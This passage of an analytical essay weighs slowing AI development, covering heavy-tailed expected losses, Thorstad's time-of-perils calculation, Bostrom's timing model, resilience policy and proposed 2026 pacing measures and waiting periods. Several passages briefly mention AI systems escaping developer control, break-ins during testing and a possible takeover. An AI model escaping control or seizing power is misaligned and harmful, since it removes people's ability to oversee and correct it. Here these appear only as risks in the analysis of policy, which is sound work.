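Unlikely outcomes can dominate an average. Suppose a loss of 1 unit has a 10% chance, and each tenfold larger loss is five times less likely. The contributions to the expected loss are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss is instead twenty times less likely, the contributions halve each time and add up to 0.2. The expected loss therefore depends heavily on how quickly the probabilities fall, and a small change in that rate can make it infinite.

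The economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind in 2009 while studying climate change. Because data on extreme outcomes are scarce, a forecast that accounts for this uncertainty gives those outcomes more probability than a bell curve would. If the harm from losing consumption also grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss can be infinite, and society should apparently give up almost anything to avoid it. Weitzman limited the worst possible loss to get a usable answer, but the answer then depended on the limit he chose. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the result holds only for particular combinations of probabilities and preferences.

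Losing everyone now alive to AI would be an enormous but finite loss, so Weitzman's infinity doesn't arise if only present people count, but it could if future people count too. If the future could hold 10^16 people, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million would save 100 million lives in expectation. By that reasoning, almost any project with some remote connection to survival would be worth more than curing a disease.

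The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that ignoring tiny probabilities also causes problems. Suppose you are offered a long series of trades, each of which lowers your chance of success by 1% of its current value and makes the prize a thousand times larger. Each trade looks good, but after about 1,400 of them your chance is below one in a million. To avoid ending up with such a small chance, you have to refuse one of the trades, even though it would make the prize a thousand times larger and barely reduce your chance of winning it.

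Neither side has a satisfying answer, but governments can mostly avoid the problem. A risk of 1% or 5% isn't tiny by public safety standards, and Jones's figures don't depend on future generations. The objection is much stronger against the claim that one person's small project matters more than anything else because the future might be vast.

### Does a long future make prevention more valuable?

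Even when the future could be vast, it adds little value to prevention if the danger never goes away. In his paper on the "time of perils", Thorstad first considers what happens if risk never falls. Let each century that civilisation survives be worth v, and let the risk be r in every century. The expected value of the future is:

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

Now reduce this century's risk, and only this century's, by a fraction f. The chance of surviving it rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. Civilisation has to survive this century to reach any later one, so every term in the sum grows in the same proportion, and the total becomes v(1 − r + fr)/r. The gain is:

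v(1 − r + fr)/r − v(1 − r)/r = fv

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether r is 2% or 50%. Eliminating it is worth one century. A higher r means there is more risk to remove, but also that the civilisation you save is likely to perish sooner. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a similar effect in economic terms. The risk of extinction acts as a discount rate, so acknowledging it makes future benefits count for less and weakens the incentive to prevent extinction.

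Cutting this century's risk therefore has astronomical value only if risk falls later. The next table assumes that risk is 20% a century, that it is cut to 18% for this century only, and that it eventually drops to Ord's natural rate of 1 in 10,000 a century.

| When risk falls | Value of the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.1 |
| After this century | 200 |
| After 10 centuries | 27 |
| After 20 centuries | 3 |
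| After 50 centuries | 0.1 |

Risk may well fall soon, as Ord hopes, though Thorstad doubts it because safer centuries would require someone to control every later dangerous technology. Even a small chance that he is wrong greatly raises the value of cutting risk now. If you give only a 1% chance to risk falling after this century, and otherwise expect it never to fall, the cut is worth about 2 centuries, or twenty times the result for constant risk. Most of that value comes from the unlikely case, which will trouble anyone who distrusts bets on unlikely models.

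Another reply is that later centuries may be worth more than this one. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, the gain is fv/r, which is five times larger at a risk of 20% but still not astronomical. Safety work could also have lasting effects, such as institutions that reduce risk in every later century. Thorstad's basic calculation leaves these effects out by design.

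For most decisions about AI, the best reply to Thorstad's result is that even one century is worth a great deal. It includes the lives of more than eight billion people, whose interests can justify a large effort without any assumption about the distant future. The result weakens the claim that preventing extinction must outweigh every other cause, but it barely affects the ordinary case for prevention.

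### What caution costs

Delaying AI could also cost lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building superintelligence at once then increases life expectancy if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies:

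(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between now and never. When waiting makes AI safer, some delay is often better. The table shows some results from the simplest version of the timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
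|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is zero if safety work achieves nothing, and short if it progresses very fast. It also depends on how people value time. With a 50% initial risk and 1% yearly safety progress, discounting future life by 3% a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

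Bostrom considers only people alive today, and he warns that a full judgement would need to include other factors. Counting future people makes waiting more attractive, because extinction would prevent every future life and a delay of a few years would not. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. His reaction is moral and does not refute the argument, but the model does omit an important outcome, in which people survive but permanently lose power.

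The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI would prevent all of them from its first day, a one-year delay would on average save more of the people now alive than would die because of it, as long as it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. This assumption overstates the harm of delay, since new medicines take years to test and distribute.

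Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself, so he often favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it. The weakness of this plan is that the system could do harm during the pause. The 2026 break-ins happened in testing, and a developer that can't contain a system gains little by postponing its release.

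Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that superintelligence might reduce the risks from engineered diseases and other technologies, so the best choice depends on how those risks compare with the risk from AI. Ord's estimates for all risks except AI total about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year. If AI carries a 10% risk and would end all the other risks, a one-year delay improves the chance of survival if it lowers the AI risk to about 9.9%. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a similar argument from growth theory, that faster technology can reduce risk by bringing safety sooner. On Ord's numbers, the other dangers are a weak reason to hurry, but they would be a strong one for someone who thought AI fairly safe and engineered pandemics very likely.

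The political risks of a pause are harder to estimate. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Enforcing it might require powerful surveillance. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where fewer people would oversee it. A pause that came too early might look pointless and discredit later warnings, and one meant to be temporary might never end. If any of these led to permanent tyranny, the pause would carry an existential risk of its own. That possibility is serious enough that a slowdown should not be assumed safe, though nobody has shown that such an outcome is as likely as the danger a slowdown would address.

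### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm from any source and recover. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

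They object to keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands mainly because this depends on a single barrier. Nuclear controls work, to some extent, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and freely available models are only months behind the best. To maintain the barrier, a government might have to license each new model, then ban open ones, and then control what researchers publish. If a breakthrough made training cheap, these controls would all fail at once, leaving society with no other defence.

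Resilience means relying on many defences in different places. When computer worms began to cause billions of dollars in damage, companies made browsers safer, paid people to report flaws and repaired software faster, and governments didn't restrict access to the internet. Programs that find software flaws far better than any person have been free for years, and defenders came to rely on them. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They admit that governments have neglected such measures because they require many agencies and a great deal of competent, ordinary policymaking.

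Resilience is attractive under every rule above except the worst-case rule, because it costs fairly little and has other uses even if AI turns out to be safe. But it reduces the loss only from disasters that leave a society able to respond. The essay is mainly about misuse, where an attacker uses someone else's tool to cause harm. If a company's own system escapes its control, the company is directly responsible, so one of the main objections to restricting it no longer applies. Better hospitals and safer power grids would make a takeover harder, but they couldn't restore human control after a successful one.

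Restriction can also support resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and they consider this a relatively mild intervention. A delay of a few months helps a country more if it uses the time to repair its software.

### The slowdown measures of 2026

These arguments can be tested on actual policies proposed in late 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. It said that society "may need the option to buy time" but did not ask for a slowdown itself, a position close to the "prepare" row in the example above.

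By September Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Later that month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress, citing the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its successors. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models available then. With current models, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

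On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to improve later ones. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

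Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these steps would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Lifland's median | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
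| 14-day wait | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for most office work | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for most office work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The training delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A waiting period also has a limited effect, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree well, but both come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low.

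The length of the delay only partly measures what Anthropic did. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work that included alignment. That could reduce the risk even if the next model arrived on the same date.

Suppose Amodei is right about the value of time, and a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% at a steady rate. A three-day delay would then cut the risk by 0.04 percentage points, saving more than three million lives in expectation. Postponing a cure for every cause of death by three days would lead to about half a million deaths. The delay would therefore save far more lives than it lost, but the risk would still be 9.96%. If a year of safety work cut the risk by only half a percentage point, the same delay would lose more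 lives than it saved. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 km/h. The comparison describes the scale fairly, though slowing down slightly is still better than not slowing down.

Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces risk, so a regulator can't be sure of meeting both a safety target and a deadline. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year, so that a rival can't take the lead. In his scenario, without new safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling, and would have to be halved about 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to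 safety, the work takes about 17 months, and the regulator has 30. Both promises can therefore hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. In practice it would have to be more productive than that, because development also needs computing power.

One way to keep both promises is to do safety research first and then follow the original path of AI development later. Computing power grows fourfold a year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to advance at the original speed. It can keep using the rest for safety research. In one version, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison shows what might be possible for someone who is already very worried.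 Gan also separates the danger of creating a stronger model from the danger of continuing to use an existing one. A pause prevents only the first danger while it lasts, so waiting without doing safety research can increase the total risk.

More safety work need not delay AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a company that moves computing power from serving customers to safety research and still develops every capability on schedule. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower.

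The AI Futures Project's example of a ceiling is a 1% existential risk per company per month. For each company, that adds up to more than 11% a year, which is higher than Ord's estimate for all causes other than AI over a century. Such a limit would be a large improvement for someone who expects a 75% chance of disaster, but anyone who starts from the AI researchers' 5% over a century would think it far too loose. It would also require assessors to measure a probability that experts can't agree on.

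Companies may not slow down on their own, even when slowing down would benefit them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that would both lose their profits in a disaster, and finds conditions under which they race forever because each expects the other to continue. Faster safety research doesn't necessarily prevent this outcome. Anthropic's delay shows that one company will make a small sacrifice alone, but it is little evidence of whether its rivals would make a large one.

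Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause followed by an attempt at an international agreement. If he is right about the danger and about the slow progress of alignment, every rule in the example favours a long slowdown over the present measures, provided the agreement holds. If he is wrong about either, the losses could be large, so it matters whether governments could reverse the decision.

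Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such an agreement could end. None of the treaties he surveyed, including those on nuclear and biological weapons, sets conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Four months is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre, so the other members could respond before a newcomer caught up. Providing an exit reduces the risk that a temporary pause becomes permanent, one of Bostrom's worries, but it also gives AI companies a reason to prepare for rapid development as soon as the limits end.
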